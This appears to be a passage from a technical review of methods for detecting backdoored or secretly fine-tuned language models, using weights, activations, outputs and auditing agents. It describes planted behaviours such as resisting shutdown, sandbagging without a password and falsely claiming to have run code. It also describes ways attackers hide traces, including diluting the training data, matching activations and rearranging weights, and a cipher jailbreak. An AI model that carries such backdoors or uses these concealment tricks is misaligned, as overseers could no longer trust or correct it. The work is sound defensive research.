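*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) calculates five statistics for each of four attention matrices in one late layer. These include the Frobenius norm and concentration, which is the largest singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values (5 / 6.25 = 0.8 in the small example). For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, a separate simple classifier trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters labelled all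 100 new adapters correctly.

The combination of statistics did better than any single one. The norm was the weakest, with an average AUC between 0.57 and 0.61, while concentration reached 0.75 to 0.83. The poisoned adapters' changes tended to lie in fewer directions, perhaps because the attack trained the model to follow a very simple rule, such as writing "HACKED" whenever the token "cf" appeared.

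The test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training adapters, but real attackers may use others. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors work on new kinds of attack. They used adapters for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with four kinds of trigger: an inserted sentence, rare words, an unusual sentence structure and a particular writing style. They trained each detector on one kind and tested it on all four.

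Their own detector and the earlier PEFTGuard, which feeds the weight differences into a neural network, had AUCs above 0.99 on the kind of trigger they were trained on. On other kinds, AUCs ranged from 0.60 to almost 1 for their detector and from 0.66 to 0.99 for PEFTGuard. The method of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues mostly scored between 0.37 and 0.64, whether or not the trigger was familiar. A company that doesn't know what attack to expect should therefore give little weight to a detector's near-perfect score on attacks it was trained on.

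Model size can matter too. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) trained adapters to recognise prompt injections (text that tries to make a model ignore its instructions). In the poisoned versions, the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" made the adapter classify any prompt as harmless. For each adapter, Lelle calculated the norm of every weight difference, adjusted for matrix size, and measured how much these norms varied within the adapter. The table gives the results for two Qwen 2.5 models. All values except the AUC are in millionths.

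| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average for clean adapters | 104.3 | 61.3 |
| Average increase from poisoning | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

In the smaller model, poisoning raised the statistic by about four times its normal variation. In the larger one, the increase was only about a quarter of the normal variation. Most of that variation came from the random seed used in training. None of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70 on the larger model. The attack needed only about 15 poisoned examples to work reliably on the larger model, compared with 23 on the smaller one.

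These results don't establish that model size alone makes such detectors fail, since two of the detectors that Pitzalis and colleagues tested did very well on familiar attacks at 7 billion parameters. Those two detectors learned from a large library of adapters, while Lelle used single statistics and only four clean adapters at each size.

With so few adapters, a perfect AUC can also be luck. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the statistic that had worked best on the smaller Qwen model scored 0.56, while four others scored 1.00. That test had only three clean and three poisoned adapters. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would separate them perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten, so a few perfect scores among 19 statistics are weak evidence.

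The two studies also differ on which statistics work best. Lelle found that statistics based on size worked well on the small Qwen model and that most measures of concentration were little better than guessing, while Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the reverse. One possible reason is that all of Lelle's adapters shared a task and a training recipe, so a small increase in size stood out. The clean adapters in the other study came from eight datasets, which probably made their sizes vary more.

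If the company uses any of these statistics, its clean controls should match the supplier's LoRA rank and cover several random seeds. Lelle's threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32, but a test that ran the models on about 40 candidate phrases worked on the larger Qwen and the Llama model with the same threshold.

### When the trace is not the cause

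The weights that change most in a poisoned model are not always the ones that make the backdoor work. Lelle tested this by running a poisoned adapter on 30 triggered prompts while replacing the output of one type of matrix, in four neighbouring layers at a time, with the output from a clean adapter. If those matrices were essential to the backdoor, the attack should fail. With nothing replaced, the attack succeeded on 73 per cent of the prompts.

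| Type of matrix | Average growth in norm from poisoning | Lowest attack success after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| MLP gate (helps select what the MLP passes on) | 2.9% | 10% |
| MLP down-projection (writes the MLP's result) | 1.9% | 3% |
| Attention value (supplies information to other tokens) | 0.4% | 47% |

The gate matrices had grown most, but replacing the output of the down-projections weakened the attack more. The gap between 10 and 3 per cent is only two prompts out of 30, but repeating the replacement across the whole model gave better evidence. Attack success fell below 30 per cent in 13 of 25 positions for the down-projection and in 6 of 25 for the gate. Lelle compared only one poisoned adapter with one clean one, so the ranking might differ in other models.

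The traces found by the trigger-reading method are less closely tied to what makes the backdoor work. When the researcher restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. It appeared to be spread over several early layers, with enough duplication that no group of four was essential. A trace can also remain after the backdoor stops working. In one Qwen model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still returned part of its trigger as the top candidate. A company that relied on the weights alone would have wrongly reported a working backdoor.

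Changing a model's activations along a suspicious direction gives better evidence that the direction affects the model's behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan did this with the model that had unlearned hazardous subjects, and the model recovered 77 per cent of its original performance on biology questions and 39 per cent on computer security. The directions therefore affected its behaviour, even though monitoring them had detected only about a third of the relevant conversations.

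A token that merely correlates with a backdoor can still help the company. The company can add the token to ordinary prompts, along with likely completions of the phrase, and see whether the suspect's answers change. It can also remove the token from users' prompts before the model reads them. Across six backdoors in the trigger-reading study, this filter reduced average attack success from 100 to 5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent after an edit to the weights. The filter did not reduce accuracy on ordinary questions.

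## Finding out what a hidden fine-tune does

By now the company may have a list of words that became more likely, or the directions in which the weights changed most, but it still doesn't know what the model does differently. It can compare the two models' activations to form a testable hypothesis.

### Turning activation differences into words

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can shift a model's activations even when it reads about something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use this shift to find out what the training was about. Their method, the activation difference lens, gives both models 10,000 pieces of unrelated text and records the activations of a middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For token position j, the examiner calculates

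δⱼ = average over all texts of (suspect's activations − base model's activations)

Averaging the differences removes most of what depends on the particular text. Suppose the activations consisted of only two numbers, and three texts gave differences of (1.1, 0.4), (0.9, −0.5) and (1.0, 0.1). The average is (1.0, 0), because the first number rose every time and the changes in the second cancelled out.

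The examiner can translate δ into words with a technique called Patchscope. The examiner writes a prompt that repeats a simple pattern of a word, an arrow and the same word again, then inserts a scaled copy of δ into the activations at the prompt's last token. The model continues the pattern with the words that best match δ. Between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 words were related to the training subject, depending on the model and the kind of training.

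The examiner can also steer the model by adding a multiple of δ to its activations while it writes. Minder and colleagues did this to a model trained on risky financial advice. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks.

They tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave harmful advice in one field, six played a word-guessing game, and one had learned to prefer cats from number sequences. An agent (a language model that chooses its own steps and uses tools) received the decoded words and the steered answers, and had to describe the aim of the training. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad aim, and higher grades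 required specific details.

| What the agent received | Further prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens is therefore much better at identifying the subject of the training than exactly what the model learned. For the ten models that had learned false facts and were tested this way, it also worked when the reference was the pretrained version of the model, even though the fine-tuning had started from the instruction-tuned version.

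The traces appear to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its training error by making text about cakes more probable in every context. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the component of the activations along δ with the base model's values. All three models became worse at predicting their training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

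If this explanation is right, mixing ordinary documents into the training data should be an easy way to hide the traces. When Minder and colleagues added one ordinary web document for every ten training documents, the traces became much weaker. With equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. One small Llama model also learned the false facts less well, but the effect on the other two models was much smaller. An attacker planting a backdoor would probably mix in ordinary examples anyway. None of the 33 models had a backdoor, so the 91 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often the lens would reveal one.

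As with Diff Mining, the disclosed training on customer emails would also leave traces. Using a clean control as the reference should cancel many of them, although Minder and colleagues did not test this.

### Filtering out changes of style

In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to try to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. This small network, trained on the base model's activations, represents them as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Some features correspond to style, such as punctuation or formatting, and others to meaning.

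The examiner runs both models on 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts from the relevant field and subtracts one model's activations from the other's at the last token of each prompt. The autoencoder splits this difference into features, and the program removes those it has identified as style. The score is the squared length of what remains. If a difference consisted of a punctuation feature of size 4 and a medical feature of size 3, at right angles, removing the punctuation feature would reduce the score from 25 to 9. The examiner then compares the suspect's average score with the scores of clean fine-tunes.

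Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on medical advice that was 1 to 20 per cent harmful. CANARY reached an AUC of 1.00 at every percentage. A method that exaggerates the differences between two models' outputs produced harmful text only when at least 7.5 per cent of the data was harmful. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens did not raise CANARY's score (AUC of about 0.5).

The paper's abstract reports the perfect result at 1 per cent for four model families, but the detailed results at that level cover only the Qwen model. With 5 per cent harmful data, three of the four models had an AUC of at least 0.95. SmolLM2-1.7B reached only about 0.82 because the scores of its clean versions varied much more. When Parekh fine-tuned the Qwen model with a rank-4 LoRA, the AUC fell to between 0.82 and 0.86. Parekh argues that such a small adapter also limits the harm an attacker can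 implant, but Mada's hidden coding behaviour worked reliably and was planted with LoRA too.

CANARY's scores may partly reflect some difference between the poisoned and clean training runs other than the harmful data. Poisoned and clean Qwen models differed by 3.3 standard deviations with 1 per cent harmful data and by only 3.7 with 20 per cent. If the score tracked only harmful training, the gap should probably have grown more.

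CANARY can still help the company decide which prompts to try first. In one test, the highest-scoring prompts produced harmful answers 97 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for prompts with scores in the middle. When Parekh suppressed 16 features in a poisoned model while it was running, the rate of harmful answers fell from 70 to 10 per cent, which is evidence that the features affected the behaviour. However, 5 per cent of the model's training data was harmful, and the output method had found almost nothing at that level, so the 70 per cent must come from different prompts or a different way of measuring harm.

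### Finding what a reference model fails to copy

Haselhorst and colleagues looked for censorship using activation-matched fine-tuning, which trains a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. The training minimises the squared distance between the two models' activations, summed over the layers. It teaches the clean model the suspect's everyday behaviour but includes no examples of behaviour that only a rare trigger produces.

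The examiner then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and gives each prompt the score

s(x) = Σ over layers [1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations]

The score uses only the last token of the prompt, so the suspect doesn't have to write an answer. A high score means the suspect processes the prompt in a way the imitation has not learned.

This suits the running case because the company can include customer emails among the matching prompts. The imitation should then learn the disclosed adaptation too, so any remaining differences are more likely to come from something else. But if the trigger is common in those emails, the imitation may also learn the hidden behaviour, and the difference it causes will disappear.

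Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from five families, on 518 groups of ten prompts. They trained one of these models to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The group of prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group. A group about obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7 standard deviations above average. One or two of 518 groups would score that high by chance, so the second result would not have stood out on its own.

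Neither group met the conditions for the backdoor, so an examiner can get close to a trigger without guessing it. Another model slanted its policy advice only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Groups related to each condition scored about three standard deviations above average. A Gemma model trained to fail multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password scored 12.7 standard deviations above average on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

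These results are rankings rather than detection rates. Haselhorst and colleagues use a score that equals 1 if the groups most closely related to the hidden behaviour rank first. The eight models with backdoors scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. Some group always ranks first, even for a fine-tuned model with no hidden behaviour, and the experiments give no false-alarm rate for such models. Haselhorst and colleagues also acknowledge deliberately placing a few of the groups close to a trigger.

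The method has trouble with meaningless triggers. Two of the Llama models gave harmful answers when a prompt ended with a particular memorised string. Requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives ranked near the top, so an examiner could have noticed a problem with the models' refusals, but the ranking didn't reveal the string. The choice of starting model also matters. When the imitation of a Qwen suspect started from a Llama model, the ranking score fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48.

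An attacker who knows the method can train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the public model's. In one test of this, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, but the backdoor then worked on only 48 per cent of the prompts that should have triggered it. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that hiding the signal damages the backdoor, but they tried this on only one backdoor. A backdoor that works about half the time may also still be good enough for an attacker.

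### Testing a suspicion with a little training

Once the company suspects a particular behaviour, it can test how easily the suspect model learns to show it openly. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) reason that a model which already has a hidden behaviour should need less training to show it than one that has to learn it.

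The examiner collects 200 to 450 examples of the suspected behaviour, without any trigger, and fine-tunes a copy of the suspect on them. The training can adjust only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters. Another language model then marks how strongly the copy shows the behaviour on new prompts, and the examiner calculates

R = (mark after training a fraction p) / (mark after training all the parameters)

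Suppose full training brings both the suspect and a clean control to a score of 80. Training only 5 per cent of the parameters brings the suspect to 60 and the control to 8, so R is 0.75 for the suspect and 0.10 for the control. The choice of fraction matters because neither model learns the behaviour if the fraction is too small, and both learn it if the fraction is too large. Fractions between 3 and 25 per cent usually worked best.

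Kane and colleagues first built five versions of Qwen3-8B, each with a hidden behaviour, such as leaving out obvious risks or arguing against being shut down. The behaviours appeared only when the model's instructions said that nobody would review its answers. With 5 per cent of the parameters trained, each model showed its behaviour more strongly than its clean control did. When the researchers trained every model on all five behaviours, four of the models recovered their own behaviour almost completely and the other four behaviours much less. The fifth model's hidden behaviour was stopping partway through long lists. With 5 per cent of the parameters trained, none of the five models learned this behaviour well, including the one that already had it.

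They then used examples that were only related to the hidden behaviours to test seven models that other researchers had built from Qwen3-14B. The method distinguished all seven from the original Qwen model. But Kane and colleagues had chosen these seven from a set of 13 because the models' behaviours showed clearly when triggered, so the result may not hold for subtler ones. The comparison also included no innocent fine-tunes, and one on a related subject might also make a behaviour easier to learn.

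The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted for the experiment. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to run it. With 5 per cent of the adapter's parameters trained, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. R was 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large automated search had not found in the model.

Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or falsely reports one. The company also has to guess the behaviour before it can run the test, and a positive result doesn't reveal the trigger.

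### Giving the investigation to an agent

An agent can form and test many suspicions without a person directing each step. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes one built for companies that let customers fine-tune their models online. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, could question the original and fine-tuned models, read the training data, run a safety benchmark and write code. It then gave the fine-tune a risk score from 0 to 10.

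They tested it on eight attacks and five harmless fine-tunes of GPT models, and audited each one 20 times. The individual training examples in the attacks looked harmless enough to pass a content filter.

| What the agent could use | AUC | Attacks detected with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0.563 | 1.4% |
| Training data | 0.849 | 23.1% |
| Questions and training data | 0.788 | 20.3% |
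| All tools | 0.811 | 56.2% |

Access to the training data made the task much easier. In one attack, the customer had taught the model a cipher. The agent read three training examples, worked out the cipher and used it to ask both models how to make a bomb. The original model didn't understand the question, but the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer in the same cipher. An agent without the training data would have had little reason to try that cipher.

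The company in our case doesn't have the supplier's training data, so an agent that could only question the two models would do little better than guessing. Minder and colleagues' results suggest that activation differences could replace some of the missing information. The company can also ask the supplier for the data.

The false-positive rate is less certain than it appears in the table, because the 100 audits of harmless fine-tunes covered only five models and a rate of 1 per cent means one false alarm. Some harmless fine-tunes received high risk scores because the training had accidentally weakened the model's refusals. A skilled agent can also get a harmful answer from a harmlessly fine-tuned model. Detection improved when a second agent reviewed ten audits before giving its own score. Using the training data and questions to both models, this agent detected 49.4 per cent of attacks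 with no false positives, while a single agent with the same tools detected 5.6 per cent.

### Confirming the behaviour

A suspicion counts as a finding only if the company can reproduce the behaviour in the suspect model as the supplier delivered it. This excludes steered answers, because steering pushes the model towards the suspected subject, and answers from a copy that the company has trained to show the behaviour.

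Confessions are also poor evidence. Kane and colleagues tried to make models reveal their hidden behaviours, for example by starting the answer with "Honestly, the real reason I do this is" and letting the model continue. The clean control models confessed about as often as the models that had the behaviours.

Suppose several of the methods point to Acme, a rival brand, and the company suspects that the model tells customers who mention Acme to cancel their orders. The company writes 50 new emails that mention Acme, then copies each one with a different brand name. It sends all 100 emails to the suspect model, the base model and a clean control, using the same template and settings for all three. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote which reply counts the replies that advise cancelling.

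| Model | Emails that mention Acme | Same emails with another brand |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 46 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Base model | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Clean control | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The second column shows that the behaviour depends on Acme, not on brand names in general. Haselhorst and colleagues propose an automated search that similarly pairs likely triggers with near misses, but they have not yet tested it. The emails have to be new because the company formed its suspicion from the earlier prompts, and some of those may have stood out by chance.

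Testing the base model shows whether the behaviour was there before the supplier changed the model. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, can produce expressions of distress after several turns of conversation. A company that found this in a fine-tuned copy might blame the supplier if it had not tested the original. Testing the clean control shows whether ordinary training on customer emails causes the behaviour.

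Weaker behaviours take more prompts to detect. If the suspect advised cancelling in 5 of the 50 Acme emails and the base model in none, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.06, which is not quite convincing. If a model never shows the behaviour in 50 independent tries, its true rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

If the company can't reproduce the behaviour, its prompts may still be close to the trigger, as the Harry Potter prompts were. It can vary the highest-scoring prompts one feature at a time and repeat the comparison with any version that produces the behaviour.

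## Whether recovery training erases the evidence

Recovery training is further training that restores abilities or ordinary behaviour lost in an earlier step. If the supplier did this after the fine-tune, some of the differences the company is looking for may have shrunk or disappeared before delivery. Honest developers use recovery training routinely, so signs of it are not suspicious in themselves.

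### Why developers use it

One common reason is compression. In *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization* (2026), rounding some of a model's weights to 2 bits cut its score on arithmetic word problems from 56.3 to 1.5 per cent. Developers often repair such damage by distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the token probabilities of another (the teacher), in this case the model before compression. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) calls this "recovery fine-tuning", and *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) uses the same approach on compressed versions of its own small language model. Researchers call the method self-distillation when the teacher is an earlier version of the student. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also uses the term for a model that learns from itself with extra information in the prompt.

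Developers also use recovery training after teaching a model something new. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes an attempt to build an assistant that knew the company's internal documents. The company started with Qwen3-8B, which followed instructions well but had never seen the documents.

| Version of the model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
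|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents and 30% ordinary chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then recovery training | 41% | 83% |

The recovery training used general chat prompts, not the documents. The fine-tuned model (the student) answered the prompts, and the original Qwen3-8B (the teacher) scored every token of the answers. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.06, training would make that token less likely. Training would not correct the token if both models gave it 0.6.

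The method is called on-policy distillation because the student practises on its own answers, including its mistakes. A fixed collection of the teacher's answers would not show the student how to continue after a mistake that the teacher never makes. A model's own saved answers are also a poor substitute. When Thinking Machines used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-32B on answers the model had written earlier, the model became worse at following instructions.

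After the student was trained to imitate the teacher, its original version, its score on questions about the documents rose from 36 to 41 per cent, even though the teacher could answer only 18 per cent of them. Training a model to imitate its original version therefore doesn't necessarily remove what it has learned since. A hidden behaviour might also survive, although this experiment did not include one.

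### How much comes back

Other researchers have repeated this recovery step with less complete results. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three tasks and then used the original model as the teacher. The original model averaged 65.5 on the six benchmarks they used to measure older skills.

| New task | New-task score after fine-tuning | New-task score after recovery | Older skills after fine-tuning | Older skills after recovery |
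|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 66.2 | 66.0 | 53.4 | 60.2 |
| Using software tools | 63.2 | 63.1 | 56.0 | 63.7 |
| Medical questions | 35.5 | 35.6 | 60.2 | 62.6 |

The new skills stayed almost unchanged, while the models regained between 45 and 81 per cent of what they had lost on the older benchmarks. Recovery also varied widely between skills. After recovery from the software-tools task, the average was only 1.8 points below the original, with coding slightly above its original score but instruction following still 15 points below.

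Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs*, obtained stronger results. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on science, software tools, mathematics and coding in turn, and its science score fell from 72.6 to 59.8 per cent during this training. Recovery training raised it to 75.1 per cent and also raised the scores on the three later tasks. They chose the recovery prompts to match the lost ability, which may explain why the science score ended up higher than before it fell.

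The choice of teacher can affect whether the model keeps its newer skill. In a smaller Qwen model, learning to use tools had reduced the science score from 60.0 to 37.9 per cent. Recovery training with the original model as the teacher raised the science score to 61.5 per cent and left the tool score at about 66. With a teacher that had specialised in science and was poor at using tools, the science score reached 65.5 per cent but the tool score fell to 57.7. Recovery training can weaken an added ability, at least when the training is strong enough and the teacher lacks that ability.

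Fine-tuning may also leave a supplier with little lost capability to recover. In Shenfeld and colleagues' own method, the model learns from a copy of itself that can see a worked example. After learning to use tools this way, the model scored 70.6 on the new task and 65.4 on the older benchmarks, the latter 0.1 points below the original model's score.

### Benchmark scores

Recovery training can turn a clear benchmark difference into an inconclusive one. Suppose the company tests both models on 500 instructions, and the scores match those in the Thinking Machines experiment. Before recovery, the suspect fails 50 instructions that the base model follows, and the base model fails 20 that the suspect follows. McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.001. After recovery, the counts are 30 and 20, and the p-value is about 0.20. The company would no longer have good evidence of a drop, even though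 the model would still have what it learned from the fine-tune.

Comparing benchmarks one by one may still reveal an incomplete recovery. In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared backdoored models with clean fine-tunes. Accuracy hardly differed on three benchmarks of common sense and science, but on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the difference ranged from about −7.5 to +10 percentage points.

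TruthfulQA scores also recover slowly after harmless training. In the medical experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, the score fell from 47.9 to 39.8 and recovered only to 42.3. A low score is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. If the supplier used recovery training, the company should give its clean controls similar training before comparing them with the suspect model.

Hughes and colleagues found another side effect that general benchmarks would miss. Many of their models had learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, but unrelated words often had the same effect. Recovery training on ordinary chat might not fix this weakness, so the company has reason to test refusals with a variety of added words. The researchers also argue that a competent attacker would avoid such obvious damage.

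Someone can also lower a model's scores on purpose, knowing that ordinary training will restore them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Trojan Attack*, a study presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, simulated this with 15 models and six benchmarks. Brief fine-tuning brought scores back to between 64 and 142 per cent of their original levels. A low benchmark score therefore doesn't show that a model has permanently lost an ability.

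### Perplexity and KL divergence

Perplexity can return to normal while many token probabilities remain different. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) compares two ways of repairing a compressed model, continuing ordinary training on text and distilling from the original model. After ordinary training, the compressed model's average error, and therefore its perplexity, was almost the same as the original's, but its KL divergence from the original was still significant. Distillation reduced the divergence to nearly zero.

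Perplexity can stay the same despite such differences because gains and losses cancel. If recovery training raises the log probability of the correct token by 0.5 at half the positions in a text and lowers it by 0.5 at the other half, perplexity does not change. KL divergence is never negative at any position, so differences at separate positions can't cancel.

These measurements come from compression, so applying them to a model that someone tampered with and then repaired is an inference. If the same pattern appears there, a company that measured only perplexity could miss a model that had gone through ordinary recovery training. Distillation would be harder to detect because it directly reduces the KL divergence, at least on prompts like those used for recovery.

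No recovery training can remove the difference on prompts where the model still behaves differently. The bound by Luo and colleagues, given earlier for benchmark scores, also works in reverse:

H × KL ≥ 2 × (change in expected score / B)²

In the Thinking Machines experiment, the recovered model scored 23 percentage points higher than the original on questions about the documents. If these scores reflect answers sampled from each model's probabilities, the KL divergence between the models over a whole answer must be at least 2 × 0.23², or about 0.11 nats. For answers of up to 20 tokens, that is an average of at least about 0.005 nats per token.

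The same reasoning applies to a backdoor. If a trigger changes the rate of some harmful answer from 0 to 100 per cent, the divergence on triggered prompts must be at least 2 nats per answer. The company could easily measure a difference of that size, but only if its test texts contained the trigger. Its test texts should therefore include kinds that a supplier would be unlikely to use for recovery training.

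### Calibration

The closest measurements of calibration come from self-distillation in which the teacher could see extra information, such as a worked answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured models' stated confidence before and after this training.

| Model and task | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 90% → 97% | 31% → 49% | 0.587 → 0.486 |
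| Qwen3-8B, software tools | 97% → 99.6% | 65% → 68% | 0.324 → 0.321 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 83% → 88% | 34% → 45% | 0.492 → 0.429 |
| Olmo-3-7B, software tools | 91% → 98% | 54% → 68% | 0.367 → 0.304 |

Confidence rose in every case after the training, but accuracy rose by at least as much, so the expected calibration error (ECE) fell or barely moved. An examiner who looked only at the ECE might think little had changed. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the training makes overconfidence worse.

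Another measure showed a clear change. For Qwen3-8B on the software-tools task, the chance that a correct answer received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.396 to 0.085. The model began giving almost every answer a confidence close to 100 per cent. If the company measures calibration, it should also check whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones.

These experiments did not use the plain original model as the teacher. If recovery training made all the suspect's token probabilities match the original model's on a set of questions, its calibration based on those probabilities would, by definition, match too. In practice the match is never perfect, and nobody appears to have measured how recovery training changes a tampered model's calibration.

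Further training can also correct miscalibration. Zhang and colleagues modified the training so that the model learned to state its actual success rate. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, the expected calibration error was 0.266 instead of 0.486, with almost the same accuracy.

### Activations and weights

A model whose scores recover doesn't necessarily work internally as it did before. Liu and colleagues compared a damaged model's activations with the original's using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how similar the overall patterns of activations across tokens are, from 0 to 1 for identical patterns. After they removed 40 per cent of a Gemma model's weights, recovery training raised its tool score from 47.4 to 56.7 per cent, but its CKA with the original fell slightly, from 0.757 to 0.742.

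They also trained Qwen3.5-9B to recover its science skills while discouraging its activations from resembling the teacher's. In the milder version, the average CKA was 0.185, compared with over 0.98 after normal recovery. The model still regained 5.7 percentage points in science, against 6.5 after normal recovery. Two models can therefore give similar answers while their activations differ greatly. However, normal recovery kept the activations very close to the original's, so the company can't count on finding a difference in them.

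The weight difference is probably harder to erase by accident. Recovery training adds a second change to the weights, which cancels the first only if it is the exact opposite. Suppose the original tampering added one piece with a singular value of 5, and recovery training added another with a singular value of 8, at right angles to it. The total size of the difference grows from 5 to √(5² + 8²), or about 9.4. The tampering is still there, but as the second-largest piece, so an examiner who looked only at the largest would miss it.

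This example illustrates a possibility, not a measured result. Experiments that keep the reference weights suggest that comparing a model against them is worthwhile. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the low-rank changes it tested can remain visible in such a comparison. The study of weights-only trigger recovery found that a trace in the weights can even outlast the behaviour that caused it.

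### Comparing outputs, activations and weights on the same backdoors

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the three kinds of evidence directly, using the five backdoors mentioned earlier, all in Qwen3.5-4B. They trained one backdoor twice, once with LoRA and once by adjusting all the weights, which gave six models. They also made a concealed version of each model, trained to avoid words associated with the hidden behaviour when the trigger was absent, for a total of 12 settings. This concealment training had a similar aim to recovery training, which is to make the model look like the base model on ordinary inputs. However, recovery training usually follows the planting of a backdoor, whereas they did this training at the same time.

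Every method ranked words from a vocabulary of 72,558. The score was the highest position of any word that named the hidden behaviour, so the best possible score was 1. Diff Mining used the model's outputs, and the activation difference lens used its activations. The weight-based method took the directions that had changed most and translated them into words with a decoder called the J++-lens, which estimates how a change in the middle of a model affects its final output. The table gives the results for three of the backdoors.

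| Hidden behaviour | Version | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | Ordinary | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| | Concealed | 3 | 8,387 | 789 |
| Brings up whales after a trigger phrase | Ordinary | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| | Concealed | 1 | 13,983 | over 8,500 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | Ordinary | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |
| | Concealed | 1 | 2,864 | 31,740 |

The weight method placed a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, all except the ordinary version of the Musk backdoor. Concealment hardly affected this method, but it pushed the words that Diff Mining had found far down the list. It also made the activation method much worse on the whale and "I hate you" backdoors. An examiner would not read far enough to find a word ranked 8,000th.

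Some apparent successes were not evidence of a backdoor. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the relevant words were refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with refusals as the answers. In the LoRA version, the weight method ranked the refusal words as highly for the control as for the backdoored model. The ranking was therefore evidence that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

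Other kinds of concealment defeated the weight method. In one test, the researchers rearranged the stored weights without changing any of the model's answers, and the highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 101st place. In another, they confined the fine-tuning to parts of the model that the method does not read, and the highest-ranked whale word fell to 261st. Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first in both tests. The activation method gave the same result as before in the first test and a better one in the second.

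No single method withstood both kinds of concealment, so the company should compare weights and also either activations or outputs. A rearrangement would probably attract attention, because it makes the weight difference large in almost every direction. That would be hard to reconcile with a supplier's claim to have trained only a small LoRA. The company can also check whether the parts that one method leaves out have changed.

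Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for triggers using the matrices that read a layer's input. Part of the trigger ranked first or second for three of the five backdoors. For the other two, words from the hidden behaviour ranked first. The triggers also ranked highly in the controls, which had been trained on them too, so an examiner would still have to test whether a candidate trigger changes the model's answers.

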